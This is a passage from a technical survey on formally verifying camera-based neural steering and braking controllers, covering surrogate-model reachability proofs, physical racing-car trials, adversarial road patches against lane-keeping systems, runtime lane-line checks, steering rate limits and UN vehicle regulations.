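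*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proves that the aircraft converges to its intended path, using CROWN to check that a measure of its error always shrinks. The theorem requires every estimate to satisfy the contract. Sampling establishes only that a chosen share of them does, so the proof still assumes that all of them do.

Other researchers include the uncertainty in the guarantee itself. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) calculate the probability that a model of the system is safe and the probability that the model fits the place where the system operates. They tested this on an artificial example and on a standard toy problem in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems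 using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) treats an estimate, such as a car's position in its lane, as the true value plus an error, and derives statistical limits on the error that depend on the system's state. *VISION-SLS* (2026) offers firm safety guarantees, but only if the bound on the perception error is valid.

### Using a contract while driving

A contract requires the true pose, which is unavailable on the road. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, therefore reverse the contract by using a small network to predict, from an estimate, a set of states that could have produced it. The controller then acts as if the car were in the riskiest one. They prove that this keeps the car safe if the set always contains the true state and if steering or braking that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

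Tests of the method in CARLA used LaneNet and YOLO, a network that detects the vehicle ahead. Three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers gave 54 scenarios. All of them were safe when the controller received the true values. When it received the networks' estimates instead, the car left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead in 45 scenarios, namely all those with fog and rain. The correction prevented this in 33 of the 45 and made the drives only 2.8% longer on average.

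Miao and colleagues traced the remaining 12 failures to moments when the predicted set did not contain the true state, which violated the proof's assumption. On separate test data, the sets contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

The assumption that responding to the riskiest pose in the predicted set guarantees safety is also doubtful for steering. Braking hard enough for a vehicle 10 m ahead is safe if the vehicle is actually 20 m ahead. But if the set contains one pose near the left edge of the lane and another near the right, steering away from one edge can push the car over the other.

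## Closed-loop proofs with a learned model of the camera

A perception contract leaves the camera out of the proof and relies on tests to show how wrong the network's estimates can be. Another approach includes the camera in the proof by training a second network, called a surrogate, to imitate it. Given the car's state, such as its offset and heading error, the surrogate generates the image that the camera would record.

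With a surrogate, the whole loop becomes a chain of functions. The surrogate turns a state into an image, the controller turns the image into a steering command, and the vehicle model turns the command into the next state:

next state = vehicle(state, controller(surrogate(state, z)))

The extra input z is a short list of numbers called latent variables. They account for everything that changes the image besides the state, such as the light. If z can take any value in a fixed range, a verifier can bound the next state over a set of current states. Repeating this step gives the reachable set, which contains every state the car can get to.

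The image may have thousands of pixels, but the verifier only has to bound a function of the state and z, which together are often four to six numbers. The input set consists of the images the surrogate can generate.

Many surrogates are conditional generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which developers train two networks against each other. The generator produces images for given states, and the second network learns to distinguish them from real ones. After training, the developer keeps only the generator.

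### Taxiing along a centreline

Katz and colleagues introduced this method in 2021 for the taxiing aircraft whose steering law was used as an example earlier. The aircraft taxis in a flight simulator, a task very close to lane keeping. Its state is its offset from the runway's centreline and its heading error, and it moves according to the kinematic bicycle model. A network estimates both quantities from a camera image, and the proportional law computes the steering from them once a second. The runway extends 10 m to either side of the centreline.

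Katz and colleagues simplified the system to make the proof feasible. They reduced colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to greyscale images of 8 by 16, each containing only 128 brightness values. They also replaced their convolutional generator with a smaller, fully connected copy. The network that estimates the state is also fully connected, so the combined network contains no convolutions.

The proof uses a grid of 128 by 128 cells, which covers offsets of up to 11 m and headings of up to 30 degrees. Each cell spans 17 cm of offset and 0.47 degrees of heading. For each cell, a verifier bounds the steering over all states in the cell and all permitted latent values. The vehicle model then gives a range of next states, and the program marks every cell that this range touches.

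The aircraft starts anywhere within 10 m of the centreline, with its heading within 10 degrees of the centreline's direction. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) reran the method in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* and found that the reachable set shrinks towards the centreline and stops changing after 22 seconds, when it consists of 661 cells, about 4% of the grid. Every cell in this set leads only to cells in the set, so the aircraft stays there indefinitely. A lane-keeping developer would want a similar proof that a car which starts off-centre comes back and stays.

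A proof that the aircraft never leaves the runway has to assume a narrower range of starting states than this result covers. An aircraft that starts 10 m out and points 10 degrees outwards crosses the edge whatever the controller does, although with exact estimates the steering law would turn it back after about 36 cm.

### How the reachable set becomes too large

The computed set always contains the true one, but it can be much larger. Suppose a controller removes a tenth of the car's offset d at each step, so the next offset is d − 0.1d. For a car between 0.8 and 1.0 m from the centre, the correction is between 0.08 and 0.1 m. A program that bounds the correction first and then subtracts it will take the largest correction from the smallest offset and the smallest correction from the largest offset, which gives a range of [0.7, 0.92] m. The true range is [0.72, 0.9] m.

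This error compounds because the computed range grows by 10% each step while the true range shrinks by 10%. After 20 steps, the computed range is 1.35 m wide and the true range is 2.4 cm.

The grid causes a second error. If the cells are 0.2 m wide, the range [0.72, 0.9] touches the cells from 0.6 to 0.8 and from 0.8 to 1.0, and the program treats both as fully reachable. The car's original cell therefore stays in the set no matter how many steps the program computes, even though the actual offset is below 0.8 m after three steps.

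Smaller cells reduce both errors, but halving a cell's width and height quadruples the number of cells. Cai and colleagues used two other remedies, composition and unrolling. Composition treats the controller and the vehicle model as a single function, so the correction stays tied to the offset. In the example, d − 0.1d becomes 0.9d, and the first error disappears. Unrolling joins several copies of the loop into one network and rounds to the grid only at the end. With three steps, the result is [0.58, 0.73], which no longer touches the original cell.

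The aircraft's vehicle model contains a tangent, which made it awkward to combine with the network. When Cai and colleagues added the model to the network as a final layer, α,β-CROWN failed because its first rough bounds on the steering angle went past 90 degrees, where the tangent is infinite. They switched to nnenum, a verifier that computes a ReLU network's exact output set and records how each output depends on the inputs. They then replaced the vehicle model with a linear approximation plus a bounded error.

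| Method | Cells reachable from one cell after two steps | Cells in the final set |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds on the steering | 55 | 661 |
| Composition, one step at a time | 40 | 383 |
| Composition, two steps at a time | 25 | 240 |

Unrolling two steps took 3,955 hours of computing, compared with 51 hours for one. But when the cells were twice as wide and twice as high, and the aircraft started within 9 m of the centreline, only the two-step method proved that the aircraft stays on the runway.

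The final 240 cells have the same area as a block 2.75 m wide and 7 degrees high. That is precise enough for a runway 20 m wide, but a car in an ordinary lane may have a margin of only 0.668 m, which is less than the width of four cells. A lane-keeping version would need smaller cells and a controller that updates more than once a second, but frequent updates make the rounding error worse, as the next benchmark shows.

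### Emergency braking as a measure of reach

The largest closed-loop proofs of this kind concern emergency braking, not steering. A car approaches a stationary obstacle in a straight line and must stop before reaching it. The controller decides only how hard to brake. A convolutional network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel image, and a second network computes the braking from this estimate and the true speed, 20 times a second. The grid has 100 by 100 cells and covers distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s.

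When Cai and colleagues analysed one step at a time, they could not prove any cell safe. Their analysis could not rule out a collision even for a car moving at 0.3 m/s almost 60 m from the obstacle. Such a car would stop within 2 cm without any braking command, because the vehicle model always includes some deceleration. But after one step its speed is still about 0.17 m/s, which is in the lowest speed cell, so the program rounds it back up to 0.3 m/s. The car also moves slightly into the next distance cell, and the program then treats that whole cell as reachable. Over repeated steps, this rounding extends the computed reachable set to the obstacle.

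Unrolling two steps proved 384 cells safe, and unrolling three proved 2,669. Simulations found crashes from 3,463 others, which left 3,868 cells, or 38.7%, undecided. A slower controller was easier to verify. Only 7.4% of cells remained undecided at 10 updates a second and 3.5% at 5, although braking became slightly worse. DAVE-2 processes 30 images a second, so a closed-loop proof for such a network would be even harder.

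In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues decided every cell of the version that updates 20 times a second. Their program first looks for crashes by sampling starting states and latent values. It then bounds the remaining cells step by step, splits those it cannot decide, and tries unrolling. Finally, it works backwards from the obstacle.

Backward analysis computes which states could lead to a crash. In the earlier example, a car can be more than 1.2 m from the centre after the next step only if it is more than 1.33 m away now. One step earlier, it must have been more than 1.48 m away. A car that starts between 0.8 and 1.0 m away is in neither set. Akinwande and colleagues carry the forward bounds to an intermediate step and then show that no state within them can reach the obstacle in the remaining time. The forward bounds therefore don't have to stay tight over all 238 steps.

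Backward analysis verified 3,774 of the 6,536 safe cells, step-by-step bounds verified 2,208, and tighter bounds with splitting verified 551. Unrolling, the main remedy in 2024, added only three, and Akinwande and colleagues do not yet know why.

| System | Proved safe | Crash found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, 2024 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Greyscale, 2026 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
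| Colour, 2026 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The greyscale proof took 1,043 GPU-hours, nearly all of them on cells that the earlier method had left undecided. A single crash marks a whole cell as unsafe, but the network does not cause most of these crashes. Under the benchmark's constants, the car could not stop in time from roughly 32% of the starting states, even with full braking from the first moment.

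The greyscale proof also restricts each of the generator's four latent variables to between −0.01 and 0.01, whereas the generator's published design draws them from a standard normal distribution. The chance that all four drawn values fall in that range is about four in a billion. Although the proof covers nearly every image detail that depends on distance, it therefore covers almost none of the other variation that the GAN learned.

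The colour version covers a wider range of conditions. Its surrogate is a world model, a network that learns to reproduce what a sensor observes in an environment. The model has only about 29,000 parameters, and its single latent variable is the height of the sun, from the horizon to directly overhead. Akinwande and colleagues decided over 80% of the cells in 550 GPU-hours. The program had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells. The undecided cells are probably harder, and the researchers estimate that the full proof would take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

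To get this far, they replaced the distance-estimating network in the published benchmark, which uses attention layers, with a convolutional one. Attention layers let distant parts of an image influence each other directly and are hard to bound tightly. In ten GPU-hours, the program verified 120 cells with the convolutional network, 55 with an attention network of similar size, and 10 with an attention network as large as the original. But the large attention network was more accurate, with an average error of 17 cm compared with 38 cm. A developer may therefore have to choose between a more accurate network and one that is practical to verify.

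### Proofs for lane following

Ma's 2024 master's thesis at Washington University in St. Louis, *Towards Verified Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Lane-Following*, applies surrogates directly to lane following. Ma combined a lane-detection network with a controller that learned by trial and error, and used a generator to link the images to the vehicle's state so that existing verifiers could analyse the system. Ma also trained the system to be easier to verify and used several controllers instead of one, which gave stronger guarantees in CARLA.

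A later study from the same group, *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025), comes closest to a closed-loop lane-keeping proof. The researchers trained a generator on 20,000 images from several CARLA towns, with the car up to 0.8 m from the lane centre and pointed up to 8.6 degrees away from the lane's direction. The property requires the car's offset from the lane centre to stay within a fixed threshold for a chosen number of steps, K, so that the car stays in its lane.

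Ma and colleagues do not divide the starting states into cells. They draw 2,000 starting states at random and use α,β-CROWN to check each one separately. Each check covers every combination of the ten latent variables at every step. If V of the N starting states pass, then with confidence 1 − δ:

share of all starting states that are safe ≥ V/N − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

For 2,000 states and 95% confidence, the last term is 0.03. If 1,900 states pass, at least 92% of starting states are safe in the surrogate system. The guarantee is worst-case over the latent variables but statistical over the starting states. It holds only if the 2,000 states come from the same distribution as the car's real starting states.

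This approach avoids rounding to a grid, and each reachable set begins as a single point. But even if all 2,000 states passed, the car could still leave its lane from up to 3% of starting states. The guarantee also ends after K steps, unlike the result for the aircraft.

Ma and colleagues also trained the controller to be easier to verify. It starts as a copy of an ordinary controller. Training then penalises wide bounds on the offset, focuses on starting states that are hard to verify, and gradually increases K. The resulting controllers drove about as well as those from three other training methods and had a much higher guaranteed share of safe starts.

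The group repeated the experiment with a one-tenth-scale car in a model city, where they adapted the generator using 400 hand-labelled photographs. This surrogate learned from a physical camera's images, whereas most others learn only from simulators. But as in the aircraft experiment, the images have only 8 by 16 pixels and the controller is a fully connected network. Neither result shows that the method works for a convolutional steering network of DAVE-2's size.

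Parameshwaran and Wang verified convolutional steering networks on 80 by 64 pixel CARLA images from a single-lane track. They used the autoencoder described earlier as their model of the camera. But they labelled its codes by steering command rather than the car's offset, and included no vehicle model, so their proofs don't show where the car goes. They list closed-loop analysis as future work.

The NVIDIA-style network failed one of the five properties when motion blur was three or four pixels long. ResNet18, a deeper network, passed all five even with a blur of five or six pixels, but failed two when brightness varied by up to 50%.

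### From the surrogate to the real camera

The main objection to all these proofs is that they apply only to images generated by a network. If the surrogate always generated clean lane markings, a controller would look safe even if worn markings caused it to steer off the road. Cai and colleagues state that safety with the GAN does not guarantee safety in the real world, and Akinwande and colleagues write that no formal guarantee relates their surrogate to the camera.

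Ma and colleagues prove that verification with a learned camera model can cover the real camera under one assumption. For every state and environment, some setting of the model's latent variables must generate an image within a distance ε of the real one. If the verifier widens every generated image by ε, the widened set always contains the real image. The computed set of next states then contains the real next state, and the same argument applies at every later step. The proof is sound if the assumption is true, but they give no measured value of ε.

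Measurements by Akinwande and colleagues suggest that ε would be large. On images from outside the training set, their colour world model had a typical error of about 30 brightness steps per pixel. The greyscale GAN's typical error was 47 steps, although its training images may have come from different scenes. For the runway images, the best surrogate was typically off by about 8 steps. ε would have to be larger than these typical errors because it has to cover the worst case. On the small DAVE network from 2018, allowing each pixel to change by ten steps produced violations on all ten photographs. Widening the images by ε would probably make most proofs impossible.

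Counterexamples are easier to transfer to the real system than proofs. If a car crashes in the surrogate system, a developer can put a simulated or real car in the same starting state and see whether it crashes too. Akinwande and colleagues cite evidence that failures found in world models have also occurred in real systems.

Physically meaningful latent variables address part of the objection because they show which conditions a proof covers, but they don't ensure that the generated images are accurate. With an ordinary GAN, nobody can tell which weather or light corresponds to a latent value between −0.01 and 0.01. The proof with the colour world model covers every height of the sun, even if it changes from one image to the next. But the model doesn't represent rain, traffic or a different road, and all of its training images came from one simulated town.

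Training can instead focus on the errors that affect control. A small shift in a lane line may matter much more than a wrong shade of sky if the controller ignores the sky. Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, penalise a surrogate whenever the controller responds differently to the surrogate's image than to the real one. They tested this on three standard control problems, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, but not on lane keeping. The penalty reduced the gap between the surrogate system's path and the original system's by 9% to 24%.

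Geng and colleagues use a surrogate with no latent variables, so it draws one image for each state. They argue that latent variables widen the reachable set without representing anything physical. Omitting them works well for the pole and cart, where the state determines the image. On a road, the same offset and heading produce different images at different places and times of day. A surrogate without latent variables can represent this variation only if the state includes its causes, which would bring back the problem of too many dimensions.

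Geng and colleagues also bound the gap statistically, using conformal prediction. They run both systems from the same random starting states and record the largest difference between the two paths in each run. Suppose a developer did this for 99 drives and sorted the differences from smallest to largest. If the 95th was 12 cm, the difference on a new drive would be at most 12 cm with a probability of at least 95%. If the surrogate car were proved to stay within 50 cm of the lane centre, the real car would then stay within 62 cm with at least the same probability, just inside the 66.8 cm margin.

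This method measures the effect of all the surrogate's errors on the car's path, so it needs no assumption about individual pixels. But it requires the new drive to come from the same distribution as the test drives, so results from tests in sunshine don't apply to drives in fog. To limit the probability of a larger difference to one in a million, a developer would need at least 999,999 test drives.

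Adding the statistical bound can greatly reduce the share of cases that can be proved. On the pole-and-cart problem, the share of successful starting cells that Geng and colleagues could certify fell from 85% to 13%. On a pendulum it fell from 93% to 65%, and on a car that has to climb a hill it fell only from 96% to 94%. The pole is naturally unstable, so small differences between the images quickly lead to large differences between the paths. A lane-keeping car is probably less sensitive, because a working controller corrects small deviations.

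In these tests, the "real" images came from the control problems' own graphics, not from a physical camera. Geng and colleagues also widened the reachable set only at the final step. That is enough to show that a system reaches its goal, but a lane-keeping proof would have to widen the set at every step. In a later version of the study, they add a braking problem but leave the statistical link to the real system for future work. They also find that, on average, bounding the camera and controller networks causes between 67% and 78% of the excess width of the reachable sets, and the equations of motion cause the rest. For these systems, better bounds on the networks would therefore help more than better bounds on the motion.

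A learned surrogate may not produce every image that can occur, so *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) avoids learning the images. It divides a scene into objects, describes how each one moves or rotates as the state changes, and computes sound bounds on every pixel of the combined image. This extends exact camera geometry to scenes whose parts move separately. Bounding a colour image of 100 by 100 pixels took between 4 and 26 seconds, and the reachable sets remained useful for several steps.

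Estornell and colleagues tested only simple control problems with poles and jointed arms, not driving. A lane marking could be one of the objects, but when the car moves sideways, the marking's image slants as well as shifts, so the method would have to include that transformation. Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that a real system would need further evidence that the simulated scene matches what the camera records.

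## From a verified bound to behaviour on real roads

A proof about a steering network applies to a real car only if several assumptions about the camera, the software, the car and the people on the road are true. If one of them is false, the car can leave its lane even though the proof is correct.

### Five assumptions between the proof and the car

The proof applies only to camera images in the verified set. Suppose a developer has proved that a network steers acceptably on one route in every strength of simulated fog, where each image is a blend of a clear view and a foggy one. If a raindrop on the windscreen smears the left-hand line on the real route, the proof doesn't cover the smeared image, because it isn't such a blend.

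The specification must describe safe steering. Most lane-keeping specifications require the car to stay near the centre of its lane, but at roadworks the lane may end at a row of cones, and a network that meets such a specification will steer into the cones.

The proof applies to the car only if the program in the car computes the same function as the network in the proof. Developers often store weights with fewer digits to make a network run faster, and the rounded weights define a different function. Image processing can also cause a mismatch. If the car's software supplies the colour channels in the order blue, green, red, and the network expects red first, yellow lane markings appear cyan in the network's input. Cameras also adjust their exposure to the scene, and a blend of two fixed exposures may not include the resulting changes in overall brightness.

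Differences in arithmetic can also make a verified result false. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) describes a search for inputs on which the results of two verifiers are false. The attack in *No Soundness in the Real World* uses networks built to behave differently depending on the order and precision of the computer's arithmetic, and it worked against every verifier tested. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a network, but a dishonest supplier could build one.

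The car must respond to steering commands as the vehicle model does. The bicycle model used so far has no delay, whereas a real camera, network and steering motor all take time. For small angles and a total delay of τ seconds, the proportional law gives this equation, where s is the distance travelled and each prime means a rate of change per metre:

d″(s) = −(1 / L) · [k₁·d(s − vτ) + k₂·d′(s − vτ)]

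Speed appears only in the product vτ, the distance the car covers during the delay. With the gains used earlier (4 degrees of steering per metre of offset and half a degree per degree of heading error) and a wheelbase of 3.005 m, the car is stable only if that distance is below about 4.8 m. The delay can be up to 0.53 s at 20 mph but only 0.16 s at 30 m/s. With a longer delay, the car weaves more and more widely, even if every steering output is right for the image it came from.

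Finally, people must behave as the developer expects. The lane-keeping proofs described so far include no other traffic, so they don't cover a lorry that cuts in and hides a lane marking. A supervised system also depends on the driver noticing an error and taking over in time. As calculated earlier, a ten-degree error at the steering wheel can take a centred car out of its lane in about two thirds of a second at 30 m/s, which is too little time for almost any driver to notice and correct it.

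The proof covers a drive only if all five assumptions hold. If each fails on one drive in a hundred, up to five drives in a hundred fall outside the proof, and a tighter verified bound does not reduce that number.

### Verified steering on a small racing car

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) compared proofs about steering with physical runs of a one-tenth-scale racing car in a corridor with right-angle bends. The car uses a LiDAR scanner instead of a camera, measuring the distance to the walls along a fan of laser rays. Ten times a second, a network turns these distances into a steering angle of up to 15 degrees either way. The networks have two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons and are fully connected because convolutional networks were harder for the available tools to verify.

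A corridor is much easier to model than a road because the length of every ray can be calculated from the car's position and heading with trigonometry. The car follows the kinematic bicycle model and reaches about 2.4 m/s. The property requires that, from any starting point in a strip 20 cm wide, the car stay at least 30 cm from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to round one corner.

A full scan has 1,081 rays, but the verifier, Verisig, could handle only about 40. If the car's position is slightly uncertain, a ray near a corner might hit either of two walls, and Verisig has to follow each possibility separately. Ivanov and colleagues therefore cut the starting strip into pieces 2 or 5 mm wide and analysed each one:

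| Rays | Networks tried | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 12 | 10 |
| 41 | 2 | 1, except for two of its 100 pieces |
| 61 | 2 | 0 |

Judging by the average time per piece, each complete 21-ray proof took about 50 to 470 processor-hours. The network accounted for only around a tenth of that time, and the car's motion and the geometry of the walls accounted for the rest.

The team then drove each of the twelve 21-ray networks ten times in each of two corridors. Both corridors had the dimensions assumed in the proof, but the team had covered most of the reflective surfaces in one. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall, a weaker requirement than the 30 cm clearance in the proof.

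| Networks | Safe runs, reflections covered | Safe runs, corridor unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Ten verified | 90 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| Two not verified | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

According to the proofs, all 200 runs with verified networks should have been safe, but 46 ended in a crash, mainly because of reflections. When a laser ray bounces off a shiny surface, the scanner receives nothing back and reports a clear path in that direction, so the network steers as if part of the wall were missing. Ivanov and colleagues blame the same fault for the crashes in the covered corridor, where they could not remove every reflection. More than 90% of the other rays came within 5 cm of the model's prediction. The proofs did not guarantee safety in these runs because some sensor readings were outside the input set.

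The team reproduced the fault in simulation by removing five rays at random near the corner. With this fault, four of the verified networks were safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of simulated runs. In the unchanged corridor, the same four had been safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 of their ten real runs. A fault model based on failed runs therefore distinguished safer networks from less safe ones, although all four had been verified. But the team could not train a network that withstood these faults.

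Ivanov and colleagues conclude that the verification result is strongly correlated with safe performance when there are no reflections. Their figures support a weaker claim, because the two unverified networks did just as well in the covered corridor. The training method was a better predictor of safety. In the unchanged corridor, the six networks trained with the newer of two algorithms were safe in 50 of 60 runs, and the other six in 22 of 60. How hard a network was to verify may also help predict safety. In the same corridor, the networks that Verisig could verify in 5 mm pieces were safe in 52 of 70 runs, compared with 12 of 30 for those that needed 2 mm pieces. However, all the networks that needed 2 mm pieces were trained with the older algorithm, so the effects of training method and verification difficulty are hard to separate.

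### Camera networks outside the simulator

Worn paint and glare could cause problems for a camera similar to those caused by the missing laser rays. Very little physical evidence exists on this, because no published study appears to have verified a convolutional steering network from pixels to output and then tested its driving outside a simulator.

Ma and colleagues come closest, with their fully connected network and one-tenth-scale car in a model city. Their proof concerns images from a learned generator. They don't state how many drives the physical car made or how often it left its lane. They measure performance by adding up a score over 200 steps, where each step scores 1 at the lane centre, falling to 0 at the safety threshold. A car that spent 190 steps on the centreline and ten outside the lane would score 190 out of 200, so a high score doesn't show that the car stayed in its lane.

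Cheng and Yan also used a physical one-tenth-scale car, but their proof covered only the layers after the convolutions. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* applied verification to a robot's small convolutional network, but the results gave almost no information. When each value in the normalised image could change by 0.001, the computed range for the horizontal position of the track's centre ran from 9 to 107 in an image 112 pixels wide. With a change of 0.01, the range covered the entire image. The paper reports no drive with a verified network.

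### Patches and false lines on the road

Tests on production systems show that changes to the road surface that no current proof covers can take a car out of its lane. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen et al., 2020) studied openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that keeps a car centred in its lane. The study used road patches that look dirty but make the network detect a bent lane. In 80 scenarios based on recorded drives, at least 97.5% of the attacks succeeded. They took the car out of its lane in an average of 0.9 seconds or less, while a typical driver needs about 2.5 seconds to react.

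In a simulator, the attack made the car hit a barrier or an oncoming lorry every time. The team also injected a recorded attack into the system of a real car, which then hit dummy obstacles in all ten trials, even with automatic emergency braking switched on. The injection did not test whether the car's camera would have picked up a patch on the road.

Simpler changes can also mislead a lane-keeping system. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes an experiment in which a few small stickers, on a stretch of road without a lane line, led a Tesla Model S towards the adjacent lane. In another, a drone misled the same model of car by projecting false lines onto the road at night.

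The attacks show that the verified sets leave out some dangerous images. They don't contradict a published proof, because there was none for these networks. A pixel box allows a tiny change everywhere in the image and a fog blend changes the whole image together, but a patch changes one area a great deal. A verifier could cover patches by letting every pixel in the patched area take any brightness that dirt might have. For openpilot the proof would probably fail, because the patches that Sato and colleagues found would be counterexamples.

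Openpilot limits how fast the steering can change, and Sato and colleagues calculate that a successful attack on a single image moves a car at 45 mph sideways by at most 0.3 mm. To do serious harm, a patch has to keep working over many images, and each image depends on how far the car has already turned. A closed-loop proof can represent this feedback if its camera model includes patches, but a stability proof for isolated images doesn't.

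Ordinary dirt is far less dangerous than an optimised pattern, for the same reason that random pixel noise is less dangerous than a change that follows the network's gradient. False lines, however, are simple shapes that can occur without an attacker, since old markings and tar seams can resemble lane lines.

### Checking the lane lines during the drive

No developer can list every misleading image in advance, but a system can check the network's output for each image as it arrives. The monitors on neuron ranges described earlier test whether an image resembles the training data. A more direct check tests whether the lane lines that a network reports are really in the image.

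Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, propose an architecture for such checks. They start from an older idea, a simple, trusted controller that can take over from a complicated one. The Boeing 777, for example, has a secondary controller based on the control laws of the 747. But in a car the difficult part is usually perception, and a simple controller would still have to find the lane. They therefore require the main system to supply evidence, called a certificate, for each action it proposes. A small monitor only has to check the evidence, which is much easier than finding it.

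For lane lines, the check works as follows:

1. The main system sends the camera image, the two proposed lines as curves in a view from above, and the settings needed to compare them. The camera signs the image digitally, so the main system cannot alter it.
2. The monitor checks that the lines are roughly parallel and the right distance apart, which is 12 feet on an American freeway.
3. It uses standard filters to pick out bright areas and edges in the image.
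4. It projects each proposed line onto the image and searches for the place where a line of that shape fits best. This place must lie on the proposed line, and the fit must be good enough.

Jackson and colleagues tried the check on recorded openpilot drives. It detected several wrong lane lines, which openpilot corrected by itself within a few seconds. It also failed when queuing cars hid the lines or when the paint was badly faded. Each check took about 0.18 s on a laptop. If the car waited for the result before steering, the delay alone would exceed the 0.16 s that the loop in the earlier example can tolerate at 30 m/s. Jackson and colleagues expect that better code would make the check fast enough.

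They also tested an image from a Tesla that had nearly hit a concrete barrier, apparently because sunlight on the barrier looked like a lane line. The proposed lines failed the geometric test. A similar reflection might pass it, so they designed another check that uses LiDAR to confirm the lines lie on the ground. On a model car, it rejected a strip of tape they had raised on a platform to look like a normal line. But the check depends on a program that locates the ground, and that program is itself too complicated to verify easily.

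The lane monitor has no formal proof of correctness. Jackson and colleagues proved a different monitor correct, a 32-line program that uses LiDAR points to confirm that no large obstacle is within stopping distance. The lane monitor is 325 lines long, including library code. A proof would show that it performs its tests correctly, but not that every detected line that passes them is a lane boundary. A false line with the right shape and spacing could pass, because a lane marking is a social convention and not a physical obstacle.

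This kind of check needs a network that reports lane lines. DAVE-2 returns only a steering value, so the monitor has no evidence to check, and Jackson and colleagues list end-to-end networks as a basic limitation of their approach. The car also needs a safe response when the monitor rejects a certificate. Jackson and colleagues' test system sent a stop command, which could be dangerous on a motorway.

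### Fixed limits on steering

The simplest safeguard is a few lines of ordinary code between the network and the steering motor. The openpilot version that Sato and colleagues tested allows the steering angle to change by at most 0.25 degrees every 10 milliseconds. Code for such a limit needs only three cases:

if wanted > old + 0.25, then new = old + 0.25

if wanted < old − 0.25, then new = old − 0.25

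otherwise, new = wanted

In each case the new angle is within 0.25 degrees of the old one, whatever the network does, so the proof needs neither the network's weights nor a set of images. The proof must also cover the case where the network returns the floating-point value "not a number", because both comparisons are then false and the code passes the value on to the motor. Tools that verify ordinary programs can find cases like this, and one extra line of code fixes it. A limit on the motor's torque has the same form.

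The bicycle model shows what the limit achieves. Suppose a fault turns the steering in one direction as fast as the limit allows, starting with the car centred, parallel to the lane and steering straight ahead. If the front wheels turn at r radians per second, then after T seconds the car has moved sideways by

v²·r·T³ / 6L

The 0.3 mm figure implies that the limit applies to the angle of the steering wheel. The limit therefore lets the steering wheel turn at up to 25 degrees per second, which turns the front wheels at about 1.4 degrees per second in a car with the Nissan Leaf's steering ratio. With the same wheelbase and lane margin as before, the car takes at least 1.8 seconds to leave its lane at 20 mph and at least 0.8 seconds at 30 m/s. Both times are shorter than the 2.5 seconds a driver needs.

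A stricter limit would give the driver more time but make the system less useful. To guarantee the driver 2.5 seconds at 30 m/s, the system could turn the steering wheel at no more than 0.85 degrees per second, a thirtieth of the present limit. The car would need seven seconds to steer into a bend with a radius of 500 m.

A steering limit can also invalidate another proof. In an example from Hsieh and colleagues' study of LaneNet, a slow-moving car near the edge of its lane had to steer at least 10.7 degrees to the right in the next tenth of a second. With steering limited to 1.4 degrees per second, reaching that angle would take more than seven seconds. A closed-loop proof therefore has to include any limit that the real car applies.

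| | Proof about the network | Lane-line check | Fixed rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | every image in a defined set | each image the camera takes | every command, whatever the image |
| Establishes | the output, or its error, stays within stated bounds | the reported lines have a plausible shape and match the picture | the commanded angle changes no faster than the limit |
| Depends on | real images belonging to the set | visible markings and a safe response to rejection | correct code and a motor that obeys it |
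| Leaves open | errors on all other images | false lines that look real | a steady drift out of the lane |

Only the proof about the network can show, before a drive, that the network will steer acceptably for every image in a set. The other two methods work on unforeseen images, but they show much less about where the car will go.

### What UN regulations ask for

In countries that apply the UN's vehicle regulations, an authority approves each type of vehicle before manufacturers can sell it. Regulation 79 covers steering equipment, including automatic steering functions. Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the system drives while it is active. Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers systems that steer and control speed while a driver supervises.

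The introduction to the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) describes how an authority assesses such a system through an audit of the manufacturer's documents, tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring of cars in use. An annex covers the credibility of simulations. These kinds of evidence do not include a formal proof about a network.

A manufacturer could still offer a proof as part of a design analysis under Regulation 171. The regulation states that some requirements are hard to check by testing and easier to check by examining the design, for example by analysing the control strategy. It words these as things the system "shall be designed to" do. Its introduction does not, however, guarantee any particular credit for a proof.

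Other parts of Regulation 171 are relevant to the assumptions behind a proof. The manufacturer must define the system's boundaries, the measurable conditions in which it is designed to assist, and could choose boundaries that match the verified conditions. The software relevant to the approval has an identification number, and a developer could link a proof to that number so that the proof lapses when the software changes.

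Regulation 171 leaves responsibility with the driver but acknowledges that drivers tend to supervise a system less as it gets better. The car has to monitor whether the driver's hands are on the wheel or eyes are on the road. UNECE notes that these systems cannot directly detect when a driver's mind wanders.

The rules are changing quickly. According to the Council of the EU, amendments to Regulations 79, 157 and 171 were all due for a possible vote in June 2026. In the preparatory talks on Regulation 171, Norway objected that more hands-off driving and more manoeuvres started by the system could bring driver assistance too close to automated driving, according to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

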